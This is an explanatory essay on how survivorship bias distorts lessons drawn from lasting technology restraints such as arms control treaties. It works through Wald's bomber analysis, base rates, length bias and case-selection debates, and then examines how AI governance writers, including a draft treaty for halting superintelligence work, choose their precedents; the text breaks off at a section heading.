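# Survivorship bias in lessons drawn from lasting technology restraints

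## What is survivorship bias, and how does it enter lessons about technology restraint?

A technology restraint is a decision, rule or agreement not to build, test, deploy or use a technology that someone has reason to want. Some restraints are treaties, such as the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, which commits its members not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Others are choices governments made on their own, often quietly. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists many candidates, including radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, and most of the about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered.

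People usually study such cases because a newer technology worries them (for Maas it is advanced AI). They tend to argue that the restraints that have lasted for decades have features in common, so a new restraint with those features should last too. The shared features might be that outsiders could spot a violation, that only a few states had to agree, or that nobody yet depended on the technology.

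The middle step is the weak one, because it describes only the restraints that lasted. Suppose outsiders could easily check every one of them. To learn whether easy verification helps restraints last, we would also need to know how easily outsiders could check the ones that failed. If the restraints that fell apart within three years were just as easy to check, ease of checking would not help predict whether the next restraint will hold, and further study of the lasting ones would not reveal this.

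Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that lasted as if they were all the cases. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the everyday example of average returns on mutual funds. An average computed from the funds on sale today leaves out those that did badly and then closed or merged. It is correct for today's funds but a poor estimate of what an investor picking a fund twenty years ago could have expected.

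The main claim in Maas's essay, that restraint happens more often than people assume, is more modest than the argument about shared features. A list of successes is decent evidence for it, since a single case is enough to show that restraint is possible. Maas also warns that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. A list of successes isn't enough to support that warning, which depends on those features having helped bring about the bans.

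### Wald's missing bombers

The standard illustration of survivorship bias is a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked on military problems during the Second World War. In the version that circulates online, air force officers see that returning bombers have many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they decide to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the bombers hit there did not come back.

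Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for evidence of this scene and found only two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group, and eight highly technical memoranda by Wald. In a postscript, Casselman adds a later note by Wallis, which confirms that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes and that Wald's reasoning showed why this was a mistake. This supports the core of the story, but nothing supports the dramatic meeting. Casselman also writes that Wald gave no advice on what the military should do, which is a little too strong. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the memoranda, remarks that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor".

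Wald's actual work is more useful here than the legend. The statisticians Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego explained it readably in 1984, and Casselman goes through their main example, which uses made-up numbers. Four hundred bombers leave and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Nothing is known about the other 20 except that they did not return.

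Wald wanted to find the probability $q$ that a plane survives a hit. In the simplest version, he assumed that only enemy fire brings planes down and that earlier hits do not make the next one deadlier. Suppose a share $s_i$ of the whole fleet came home with $i$ hits. If the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark a plane but never harm it, the share with $i$ marks would have been larger, $s_i/q^i$, because only a fraction $q^i$ of those planes survived the live ammunition. Adding these shares for one or more hits gives the share of the fleet that the enemy hit at all. That share is known to be 0.20, because 320 of the 400 planes came home untouched and the enemy must have hit the other 80.

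$$\frac{0.08}{q}+\frac{0.05}{q^2}+\frac{0.01}{q^3}+\frac{0.005}{q^4}+\frac{0.005}{q^5}=0.20$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.85$, so a hit brought a plane down about 15% of the time. Wald could then estimate that roughly 12 of the 20 missing planes went down at the first hit they took. He could infer this about the missing planes because he had a record that 400 took off. Someone with data on only the 380 returning planes could not write down the equation.

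To work out where to put armour, Wald used a second invented mission, in which 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them. He compared each part's share of those hits with its share of the plane's exposed area.

| Part of the plane | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit there downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
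| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

If hits land in proportion to area, the chance of surviving a hit on a given part is the part's share of the observed hits, divided by its share of the area, times the overall $q$ (again 0.85). For the engines, this is 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85, or about 0.61. A hit on an engine is about eight times as likely to be fatal as a hit on the fuselage, even though the returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines (78 against 39).

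The calculation depends entirely on the column for area, which cannot be worked out from the returning planes. Wald proved this with the example of a plane that has two parts, where all the holes on the returning planes are in one part. The enemy may never hit the other part, or every hit on it may be fatal, and the returning planes would look the same in both cases. Wald's solution was to use outside knowledge, either of how widely the enemy's guns scatter their fire or from an experiment with dummy bullets.

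When such knowledge was incomplete, he calculated a range. In one of his examples, if each hit cuts the chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%, the chance of surviving two hits is between 0.64 and 0.76. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) sees this as an early form of what statisticians now call partial identification, which means finding the answers that are consistent with the data and assumptions when there is more than one.

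### From bombers to agreements

The features that lasting restraints share, like the holes on the returning bombers, describe only the survivors. Finding out whether a feature helps a restraint last requires knowing how common it was among all attempted restraints, including those that ended. If it was just as common among those that ended, it makes no visible difference, and if it was more common among them, it may do harm.

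That knowledge was available for bombers, because the air force knew how many planes it had sent out and anyone can measure a fuselage. Nobody keeps a comparable register of restraints. A treaty leaves a text and a date of signature, while a proposal that a ministry dropped after two meetings may leave a single memo in an archive, or nothing. Researchers also have no equivalent of the dummy bullet, since they can't assign inspection rules to agreements at random and see which agreements hold. A comparison of restraints will therefore rest on weaker evidence than Wald had, even after a careful search for the failures.

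In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that historical memory also errs in the other direction, a complication absent from the bomber example. People remember dangerous new weapons and the collapse of arms control agreements because they are vivid, but pay little attention to technologies that were proposed and never built. Later observers may even conclude that such a technology could never have worked, so there was nothing to restrain. On this view, people underestimate how often restraint happens.

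Maas is probably right about that, and survivorship bias can still be a problem. Forgetting unbuilt technologies distorts estimates of how often states hold back. Survivorship bias comes from ignoring restraints that failed, which distorts conclusions about what makes restraint last. Collecting more successes helps only with the first error, and it can worsen the second because a longer list of successes looks like stronger evidence that whatever they share made them last.

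A longer list can also include cases that were never restraints. Maas mentions the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving on looms. As far as anyone can tell, no weaver had considered it earlier and rejected it.

### Survivors, collapses and proposals

A fair comparison includes three groups of cases, and sorting cases into them requires five terms. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A moratorium is a declared pause, usually without legal force and often meant to be temporary. Ratification is a state's formal consent, after signing a treaty, to be bound by it; in the United States, two thirds of the Senate must first approve. Denunciation is a state's formal notice that it is leaving a treaty. Many treaties allow this, so a state can end a restraint without breaking any rule. National technical means are a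 state's own tools for monitoring other states, such as satellites and seismometers, which don't require inspectors on foreign soil.

A restraint counts as durable if it was in force and largely observed for at least 25 years, even if it later ended. Survivors are the durable restraints still in force at the end of 2026, such as the 1963 test ban.

An adopted restraint collapses when it ends because a party broke it, left it or let it lapse, however long it had lasted. Examples include the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept from 1958 to 1961, and the naval limits that ended in 1936. An agreement that lasted thirty years before a party left was durable, but it also collapsed and should still be counted among the failures.

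Never-adopted proposals are restraints that someone seriously proposed or negotiated but that never took effect. One example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. Some got further. The American and Russian presidents signed START II, a treaty to cut their countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in 1993. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, lists it as an agreement that never entered into force and that a less detailed treaty replaced in 2002. Someone who collects only treaties in force would miss START II, though it is as much a part of the record as those that took effect.

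### What it means for a restraint to have lasted

Saying that a restraint "lasted" can mean that its text is still in force, that the parties comply with it, or that it changed what they did. Whether the text is in force is the easiest to check, because the dates are public. Compliance is harder to check, because a state that cheats will try to hide it. Judging whether a restraint changed anything requires estimating what the parties would have done without it, and reasonable people can disagree about that for decades.

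Whether a restraint counts as a survivor can depend on whether researchers look at its legal status or at whether the parties obeyed it. Under the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty took effect in 1988 and was still in force in 2016, so a researcher listing restraints that year could have counted it as a 28-year survivor. By then, the Obama administration had accused Russia of violating it, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. If the accusation was right (Russia denied it), a researcher who looked at obedience would have counted the treaty as a collapse.

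That would have affected any lesson about which features help restraints last. The treaty had unusually intrusive on-site inspections, which would have counted as a feature of survivors under one version of the list and of failures under the other. Since the United States withdrew in August 2019, both versions have classed the treaty as a collapse, although they still give different dates for its failure.

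A restraint can last without changing what anyone does. The missile treaty plainly did change something, since the two sides destroyed a whole class of weapons. Many others may not have. According to the Congressional Research Service, arms control agreements during the Cold War rarely made either side accept significant changes to the nuclear forces it was planning. Such a restraint can go unbroken for years because it asks so little, much as a bomber that nobody fired at returns undamaged. If undemanding agreements last longer than demanding ones, then some of the features the survivors share will be features of undemanding agreements, and copying them into a rule that asks states to give up something they badly want would not make it last. Excluding technologies that nobody had reason to want removes the most extreme cases but leaves those where a government wanted the technology a little,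 and how much a government wanted something sixty years ago is often a matter of guesswork.

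## How far can a study of survivors alone mislead?

Someone who studies only lasting restraints can learn what share of them have some feature, such as easy verification. This share is P(feature | survived). Someone planning a new restraint needs to know how likely a restraint with that feature is to survive, which is P(survived | feature). The two numbers can be far apart, as in a lottery, where every winner bought a ticket but very few ticket buyers win.

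Bayes' rule connects them. For a feature F and adopted restraints that have either survived (S) or collapsed (C),

$$P(S\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)+P(F\mid C)\,P(C)}$$

A study of survivors measures P(F | S), the share of surviving restraints that had the feature. It doesn't measure the base rate P(S), the share of adopted restraints that survive, or P(F | C), the share of collapsed restraints that had the feature.

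### Two features with the same record among survivors

Suppose governments adopt 24 restraints, of which 8 survive and 16 collapse. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) Two features, A and B, are equally common among the survivors.

| Feature | Survivors that have it | Collapses that have it | Survival with it | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 12 of 16 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
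| B | 6 of 8 | 4 of 16 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

A and B each appear in 75% of the eight survivors, so a researcher who studies only those cases has no reason to prefer either. When the collapsed restraints are included, A does not predict survival, but a restraint with B is about four times as likely to survive as one without it.

Before anyone looks at its features, a restraint has odds of 8 to 16, or 1 to 2, of surviving. Learning that it has a feature multiplies those odds by P(F | S) / P(F | C). A study of survivors alone gives only the numerator, which is 0.75 for both A and B. For A the multiplier is 0.75 / 0.75 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 2. For B it is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 2, a 60% chance of survival.

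A researcher who studies only the survivors doesn't know how many of the 16 collapses had the feature. If *k* of them did, the survival rate is 6 / (6 + *k*) with the feature and 2 / (18 − *k*) without it. At *k* = 0, every restraint with the feature survives, compared with 11% of the others. At *k* = 16, only 27% of restraints with the feature survive, while both restraints without it do. So a feature found in three quarters of survivors might nearly guarantee survival or might make it less likely. This range, like the ones Wald calculated for bombers, assumes that the researcher knows how many cases are missing. Without a count of the collapses, the survival rate with the feature could be arbitrarily close to zero.

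Studying eighty survivors, sixty of them with the feature, would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not change the rest of the calculation.

Even the full table is weaker evidence for B than it looks. If B had nothing to do with survival, it would still appear in six or more of the eight survivors about 3% of the time by chance. A researcher who tested about thirty irrelevant features should therefore expect about one of them to appear in that many survivors.

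### Adding the proposals that nobody adopted

Now suppose that governments also considered 36 restraints that never took effect. The share of attempts that end in a surviving restraint then falls from 8 in 24 (33%) to 8 in 60 (13%). Both figures are correct. A government deciding whether to rely on a treaty it has already ratified should start from 33%, but a campaigner deciding whether to spend ten years on a draft should start from 13%, because only 40% of proposals are adopted and only a third of those survive.

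Counting failed proposals can also change how useful a feature looks. Suppose B is intrusive inspection, which helps an agreement last but discourages governments from signing it, and 30 of the 36 failed proposals included it. Then 40 proposals had B, of which 10 were adopted and 6 survived, a success rate of 15%. Of the 20 proposals without B, 14 were adopted and 2 survived, a rate of 10%. B's fourfold advantage among adopted restraints shrinks to one and a half times when all proposals are counted. If 35 of the 36 failed proposals had included B, the two rates would be equal (6 of 45 and 2 of 15), even though B would help adopted restraints survive just as much as before.

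### What a snapshot misses

Few people begin with a list of every agreement that governments ever adopted. It is more natural to start with those in force today, but this favours long-lived agreements even before anyone chooses among them, because they are in force on more dates. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) illustrates this kind of bias with a dart thrown at a line of intervals, which is twice as likely to land in an interval of length two as in one of length one.

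Suppose that every year governments sign one agreement that will last 2 years and one that will last 40. On any given date, 2 short-lived agreements and 40 long-lived ones are in force. Long-lived agreements make up half of all those signed but 95% of those in force. The average lifetime is 21 years for all signed agreements and about 38 years for those in force.

The general result needs only the mean and the variance. Let f(x) be the distribution of lifetimes, with mean μ and variance σ². If agreements start at a steady rate, the lifetimes of those in force on a random date follow the distribution x f(x)/μ, a formula that *Asymptotic behavior of the unconditional NPMLE of the length-biased survivor function* gives for patients in medical surveys. Their mean is

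$$\int_0^\infty x\cdot\frac{x f(x)}{\mu}\,dx=\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

In the example, this is 21 + 361/21, or about 38. The more lifetimes vary, the more the snapshot overstates their average. If all agreements lasted equally long, there would be no bias.

If an agreement has the same chance of ending each year whatever its age, lifetimes are exponential and σ equals μ. Agreements in force then last 2μ on average, twice the true mean. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) explains why with the example of a passenger who reaches a bus stop at a random moment. When gaps between buses are exponential, the time since the last bus doesn't affect the wait for the next, so the passenger waits on average as long as the average gap. Likewise, an agreement found in force has an average of μ years left, and by the same reasoning backwards in time, it has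 already lasted an average of μ years. If about 5% of agreements ended every year, the average signed agreement would last 20 years and the average one in force would last 40.

The factor of two is only an illustration, since governments tend to sign agreements in bursts rather than at a steady rate. Bursts can make the problem worse. If all signing had stopped thirty years ago, every agreement in force today would be at least thirty years old, even if most of those signed had collapsed within five years.

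Weighting each agreement by one over its lifetime corrects for length bias. In the example, the two short agreements count for a half each and the forty long ones for a fortieth each, so the two kinds come out equal, as they should. But no weighting can account for a proposal that never took effect, because it has a lifetime of zero and appears in no snapshot. The correction also requires the full lifetime of every agreement in the sample, which nobody knows for an agreement still in force.

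### Restraints whose lifetimes are unknown

The partial test ban of 1963 was still in force in 2026, so its lifetime is at least 63 years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are already ill when they join a study. *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* (2008) splits such a patient's survival time into the years from the onset of the disease to recruitment and the years from recruitment to death or some other endpoint. Historians know how long a treaty in force has run, but not how much longer it will last.

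Leaving out censored cases discards the longest-lived restraints, while treating their present age as their lifetime wrongly assumes that they all end in 2026. Young restraints that have not collapsed belong in neither column of the table above. One that began in 2015, for example, has not had time to reach 25 years.

The usual way out is to estimate the hazard rate, which is the rate at which restraints of a given age end, among those that have reached that age:

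$$h(t)=\frac{f(t)}{P(T>t)}$$

Here T is the lifetime. In practice, a researcher divides the number of restraints that ended at age *t* by the number that reached age *t* while under observation. The restraint from 2015 counts in the denominator for its first eleven years and then drops out, so the researcher can use those eleven years of evidence without guessing how it will end.

Hazard rates are easy to misread, though. Suppose half of all restraints are flimsy, with a 50% chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. In the first year 26% of them end. Among those that last five years, fewer than 4% end in the sixth. The rate falls because most of the flimsy ones have already ended, not because any restraint became more secure with age. Real restraints may well become more secure as officials get used to them, budgets adjust and laboratories close, but a falling hazard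 rate is not enough to show this, and the survival of a single sixty-year-old treaty is even weaker evidence.

### Unrelated causes that look related

Survivors can also mislead someone who only wants to know how the features of restraints are related. Suppose states adopt 40 restraints, of which some are easy to verify and some are undemanding, meaning that they require little of the states that accept them. The two features are unrelated, but both help a restraint survive.

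| Kind of restraint | Number adopted | Chance of surviving | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify and undemanding | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Easy to verify but demanding | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Hard to verify but undemanding | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Hard to verify and demanding | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Among all 40 restraints, ease of verification is unrelated to how demanding a restraint is. Half of the easily verified ones are undemanding, and so are half of the others. Among the 20 survivors, 9 of the 14 that are easy to verify are undemanding (64%), compared with 5 of the 6 that are hard to verify (83%). A restraint that lasted despite being hard to verify probably had some other advantage, and the only other advantage possible here is being undemanding.

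Looking only at survivors is enough to produce the link between good verification and more demanding limits among those 20. A researcher might instead conclude that good verification persuades states to accept such limits, which is plausible and may be true of real treaties. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox or collider bias. It depends on how the features combine to affect survival. If each multiplied the chance of survival by a fixed factor, the survivors would show no such link.

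### The dispute over choosing cases by outcome

Political scientists have argued about these errors for decades, mostly in work on revolutions and economic growth. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, criticised picking several cases with the same outcome and looking for what they share. Geddes argued that researchers who do this collect only half of the information they need.

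The main example was a theory that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept labour under tight control. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from one to four on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. The relationship disappeared in this larger set, where repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth and the slope was slightly negative.

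Within East Asia alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year and African ones by 1.0%, so choosing countries by region was nearly the same as choosing them by growth. A specialist in East Asia could therefore have studied every country there, fast-growing or slow, and still gone wrong. A historian of restraint who takes cases from the standard books on arms control may run the same risk if those books mostly cover treaties that lasted.

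Random sampling does not correct survivorship bias if the failures have already disappeared. Geddes imagines a military innovation that sixteenth-century states had to adopt to avoid being conquered. A random sample of eighteenth-century states would contain only adopters, so researchers could not use it to show that the innovation had mattered.

A study's end date can mislead in a similar way. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote about inflation in Chile using figures that ended in 1961, and suggested that rival groups would eventually see that pushing up prices was futile. Inflation had been 33% in both 1958 and 1959, then fell to 5% in 1960 and was 10% in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this lesson. Similarly, a restraint that looks settled at the end of 2026 may be settled, or may only look that way because the study stopped at a good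 moment.

Geddes's best-known criticism was of the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that military pressure from abroad contributes to nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that met the other conditions in Skocpol's theory and counted the wars in which they were invaded or lost territory. Only one of these eight defeats led to a revolution within twenty years (Bolivia lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952). Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

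This comparison leaves out the periods without a defeat, so it is incomplete, though it looks bad for Skocpol. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) points out that Geddes's data support the theory if foreign threat merely raises the probability of revolution. One revolution in eight defeats is a rate of 12.5%. Over about a century and a half, the nine countries also went through some sixty other twenty-year periods, with two revolutions among them, a rate of roughly 3%. Three revolutions are weak evidence for any conclusion. Still, a list of counterexamples can mislead in the same way as a list of successes. For example, a series of collapsed treaties that had inspections would not by itself show that inspections are useless.

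### What survivors alone can test

Survivors are the right cases for testing one kind of claim, that a condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome cannot happen without it. Dion defends choosing cases by outcome for such claims in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article. For example, the claim that no restraint lasts without easy verification can be tested by looking through the lasting restraints for one that lacked it. A single clear exception refutes the claim. Collapsed restraints are irrelevant to this test because a necessary condition does not guarantee success.

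In the worked example, two of the eight survivors lack A and two lack B. A researcher who studied only the survivors could therefore show that neither feature is necessary, which is useful to know before abandoning a proposal for lacking one.

Dion applied the same logic to Geddes's Latin American table. The seven defeats without a revolution don't bear on the claim that foreign threat is necessary for revolution, but Mexico and Nicaragua refute it, because Geddes classified them as having revolutions without such a threat. Geddes had conceded that a looser definition of threat might cover both countries, but objected that it would also add dozens of cases, each one country in one year, of threat without revolution. Those cases would be evidence against the claim that threat brings on revolution, but they are irrelevant to whether revolution requires threat.

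Studies of failures alone can lead to the opposite mistake. The political scientist Richard Lebow examined thirteen crises in which one state had tested another's commitment, so deterrence had failed in all of them. In eight, the defender had met the four conditions that Lebow listed as necessary for deterrence, and he took this as evidence against deterrence theory. Dion replies that the eight cases show only that the conditions are not sufficient. The theory predicts failure in the other five, where the conditions were missing. By the same reasoning, a well-verified treaty that collapsed does not refute the claim that lasting restraints need verification.

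Confirming a necessary condition is harder than refuting one, and Dion calculates how many cases are needed to confirm one. The calculation starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that every survivor must have the feature, and that half of them would have it anyway. Each survivor with the feature doubles the odds in favour of necessity. One case brings the probability to 67%, four bring it to 94%, and only five are needed to pass 95%.

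The number of survivors needed depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. If 90% of survivors would have the feature anyway, each new survivor with the feature multiplies the odds that all survivors have it by only 1/0.9, and it takes 28 in a row to raise the probability above 95% (Dion's table has 29). Eight would be enough only if no more than about two thirds of survivors would have the feature anyway. If the feature is present in 95% of survivors rather than all of them, it takes more than fifty cases to distinguish that from 90%.

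To find out how common the feature would be if it had no bearing on survival, a researcher has to look at other restraints. Such a feature should be about as common among restraints that collapsed as among those that survived. The researcher therefore needs the collapses to choose the rival hypothesis, even though Dion's test was supposed to make them unnecessary.

Some necessary conditions are trivial. Dion's example is that presidential elections need oxygen. Every lasting treaty had negotiators who shared a language or hired interpreters, and so did every treaty that failed. Mahoney and Goertz, in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, report that most methodologists now accept testing necessity with positive cases alone, but that some argue this design cannot separate trivial conditions from important ones. Dion answers that variation is no sure guide either. Election-night television coverage appears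 with elections and hardly ever without them, but nobody thinks it makes elections possible. Someone planning a restraint can easily see the problem with trivial conditions, though. If all 8 survivors and all 16 collapses had a feature, a new restraint with that feature would still have only a one in three chance of lasting.

Close study of a single lasting restraint can supply evidence that a table comparing cases leaves out. Geddes accepts that such studies are ideal for working out how something came about. If a cabinet minute recorded a minister arguing against a secret test because foreign seismometers would detect it, that would be decent evidence that monitoring restrained that government on that occasion. It would not show how often monitoring has this effect, and a similar minute might exist for an agreement that collapsed a year later.

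For that reason, even researchers who work case by case often look at failures. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, gives the example of Nina Tannenwald's study of the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, which includes the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Moral arguments did not play the role in that decision that they played in later decisions not to use the bomb. If they had been just as prominent in 1945, it would be hard to credit them with the restraint that followed. Mikkelsen's general rule is that if the process that supposedly produced an outcome was also at work where the outcome did not occur, the explanation needs to be changed or dropped.

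### Which failures count

The list of failures has no clear end, because every pamphlet calling for the abolition of some weapon is, in a sense, a restraint that never took effect. If the eight survivors and sixteen collapses stay fixed, adding 10 failed proposals gives a success rate of 24%, adding 36 gives 13%, and adding 200 gives less than 4%. A researcher could therefore get almost any base rate below 33% by changing what counts as a proposal.

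Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, propose including only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. Under this rule, a study of lasting restraints would include a treaty text that the main powers negotiated and then dropped, but exclude a resolution that no government with the technology ever discussed.

The rule leaves a lot to judgement. To decide whether a restraint could have lasted, a researcher needs some idea of what makes restraints last, which is what the study is trying to find out. Many features also come in degrees, so the researcher must choose a cutoff. *Appendix F*, a methodological note to a study of government intervention, reports that hardly any cases dropped out when the cutoff was set at either the median or the average of each variable. It also argues that leaving irrelevant cases in does limited harm, because they can only make a real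 relationship look weaker.

That last argument is unreliable. In the worked example, 2 of the 14 adopted restraints without B survive, or 14%. Adding 36 hopeless proposals that all lack B changes the figure to 2 in 50, or 4%, while survival with B stays at 60%. Survival now seems fifteen times as likely with B as without it, and B looks better only because of the added proposals. If all 36 had included B, it would have looked slightly harmful. It is better to publish the list of failures, explain why each is included, and give results for both a strict list and a generous one.

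Some failures are also more informative than others. In *A Tale of Two Cultures*, Mahoney and Goertz rank negative cases by which of the supposed causes were present. Cases with none of them are countless and reveal little about the theory. The most useful cases had all the supposed causes but not the outcome, which is direct evidence that those causes are not enough. For technology restraints, these are the agreements that had the features credited for the survivors' success but still failed.

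## Which cases do writers on AI draw on, and which do they leave out?

Writers on AI governance cite defunct agreements more often than someone worried about survivorship bias might expect. But they seldom ask why those agreements ended, and they pay little attention to pauses that collapsed within a few years or to proposals that never took effect.

Writers on AI most often turn to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up their references. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. The works deal with four problems: the early years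 of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

Writers on AI often draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. Hatz lists ten works that discuss it as a model for AI. Other recurring cases are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaties that cut American and Soviet missiles.

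The 43 works also discuss failures, usually as warnings. Some examine the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. The attempt had limited or ambiguous success. Others examine the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues write that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and they conclude that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals.

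That lesson is plausible, but a single failure can't establish it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also locks in an advantage, since it recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members to abstain, yet it has been in force since 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues compare the two cases and suggest that the outcomes differed because, by the time of the treaty, each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. This lesson is better than the first, and reaching it required comparing a failure with a survivor. But two cases can't rule out many other explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz also covers, attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

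Hatz's review of nuclear analogies never mentions the 1958–61 test moratorium, although some of the works it covers may. It also leaves out the naval treaties, which fall outside its scope.

A skewed set of cases weakens claims that arms control works, or that some feature makes it work, because those claims need a fair sample. Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even where AI is very different, partly because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and partly because it makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Neither use requires a fair sample. For example, one serious proposal for international control of atomic energy is enough to show that governments can consider such an idea.

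In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks. They choose nuclear arms control as their model partly because it has the longest record of rival superpowers successfully building verification and trust. They name four treaties: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty, START and New START. All four had ended by the time the paper appeared, but the only ending they mention is New START's expiry in February 2026.

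They concede that their premise about success may be wrong. They also describe an impressive verification tool used under the missile treaty, a detector that told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by their neutron emissions. The treaty collapsed anyway, which makes it one of the more informative cases for testing whether good verification keeps agreements alive.

### Nineteen precedents for a halt

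The most detailed use of precedent is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The paper follows each article with a discussion of its precedents.

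Apart from domestic laws, those discussions cite 19 international agreements that restrict a technology. Nine were still in force at the end of 2026, eight had ended, and two never took effect. The nine are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1963 test ban, a 1974 treaty that caps underground tests at 150 kilotons, the Outer Space Treaty, the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls. All nine have been in force for more than 25 years. The other ten are below.

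| Agreement | In effect | What Scher and colleagues cite it for |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Caps below existing levels, inventories of ships |
| CoCom (Western export controls on the Communist bloc) | 1949–1994 | Joint embargoes on sensitive equipment |
| SALT I (freeze on missile launchers) | 1972–1977 | No interference with the other side's monitoring |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | Wording on national technical means |
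| Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | Monitoring at the gates of missile factories |
| START I | 1994–2009 | On-site inspections, shared data from missile tests |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Verification by the parties themselves |
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2015; the United States left in 2018 | Relief from sanctions in return for nuclear limits |
| START II | Never | Verification by the parties themselves |
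| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Never | Wording on national technical means |

"Collapse" is a little harsh a word for two of the eight agreements that ended. START I ran its full fifteen-year term, and New START replaced it after a gap. CoCom's members dissolved it once the Cold War was over. The other six failed more clearly.

Still, this is far from a list of survivors, and some of the draft's most demanding verification provisions have precedents in treaties that no longer exist. Scher and colleagues explain the end of only one of the eight, the missile treaty. They also cite a domestic precedent for containing research, the American export rules that held back private-sector cryptography until 1996, but don't discuss why the government relaxed them.

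This is reasonable for the stated purpose of Scher and colleagues, who say that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective. A treaty that ended can show feasibility as well as one that is still in force. For example, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile plant for years under a treaty that later collapsed.

It is harder to learn from past agreements how to make one last. The draft has no expiry date, and a halt might need to hold for decades. Scher and colleagues do learn from a failure here. They note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they conclude that leaving an AI agreement should be difficult. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. They acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily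 found in past withdrawal clauses. It may be a good idea, but there is little historical evidence by which to judge it.

Scher and colleagues chose the 19 agreements for their useful provisions, so the sample can't be used to estimate a survival rate. Of the 17 that took effect, nine (53%) are still in force. The two that never took effect were both signed, which most failed proposals are not. The sample omits the Baruch Plan and the 1958–61 moratorium. The moratorium had no treaty text, so anyone looking for model clauses would naturally leave it out.

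### Eight ways to leave an agreement

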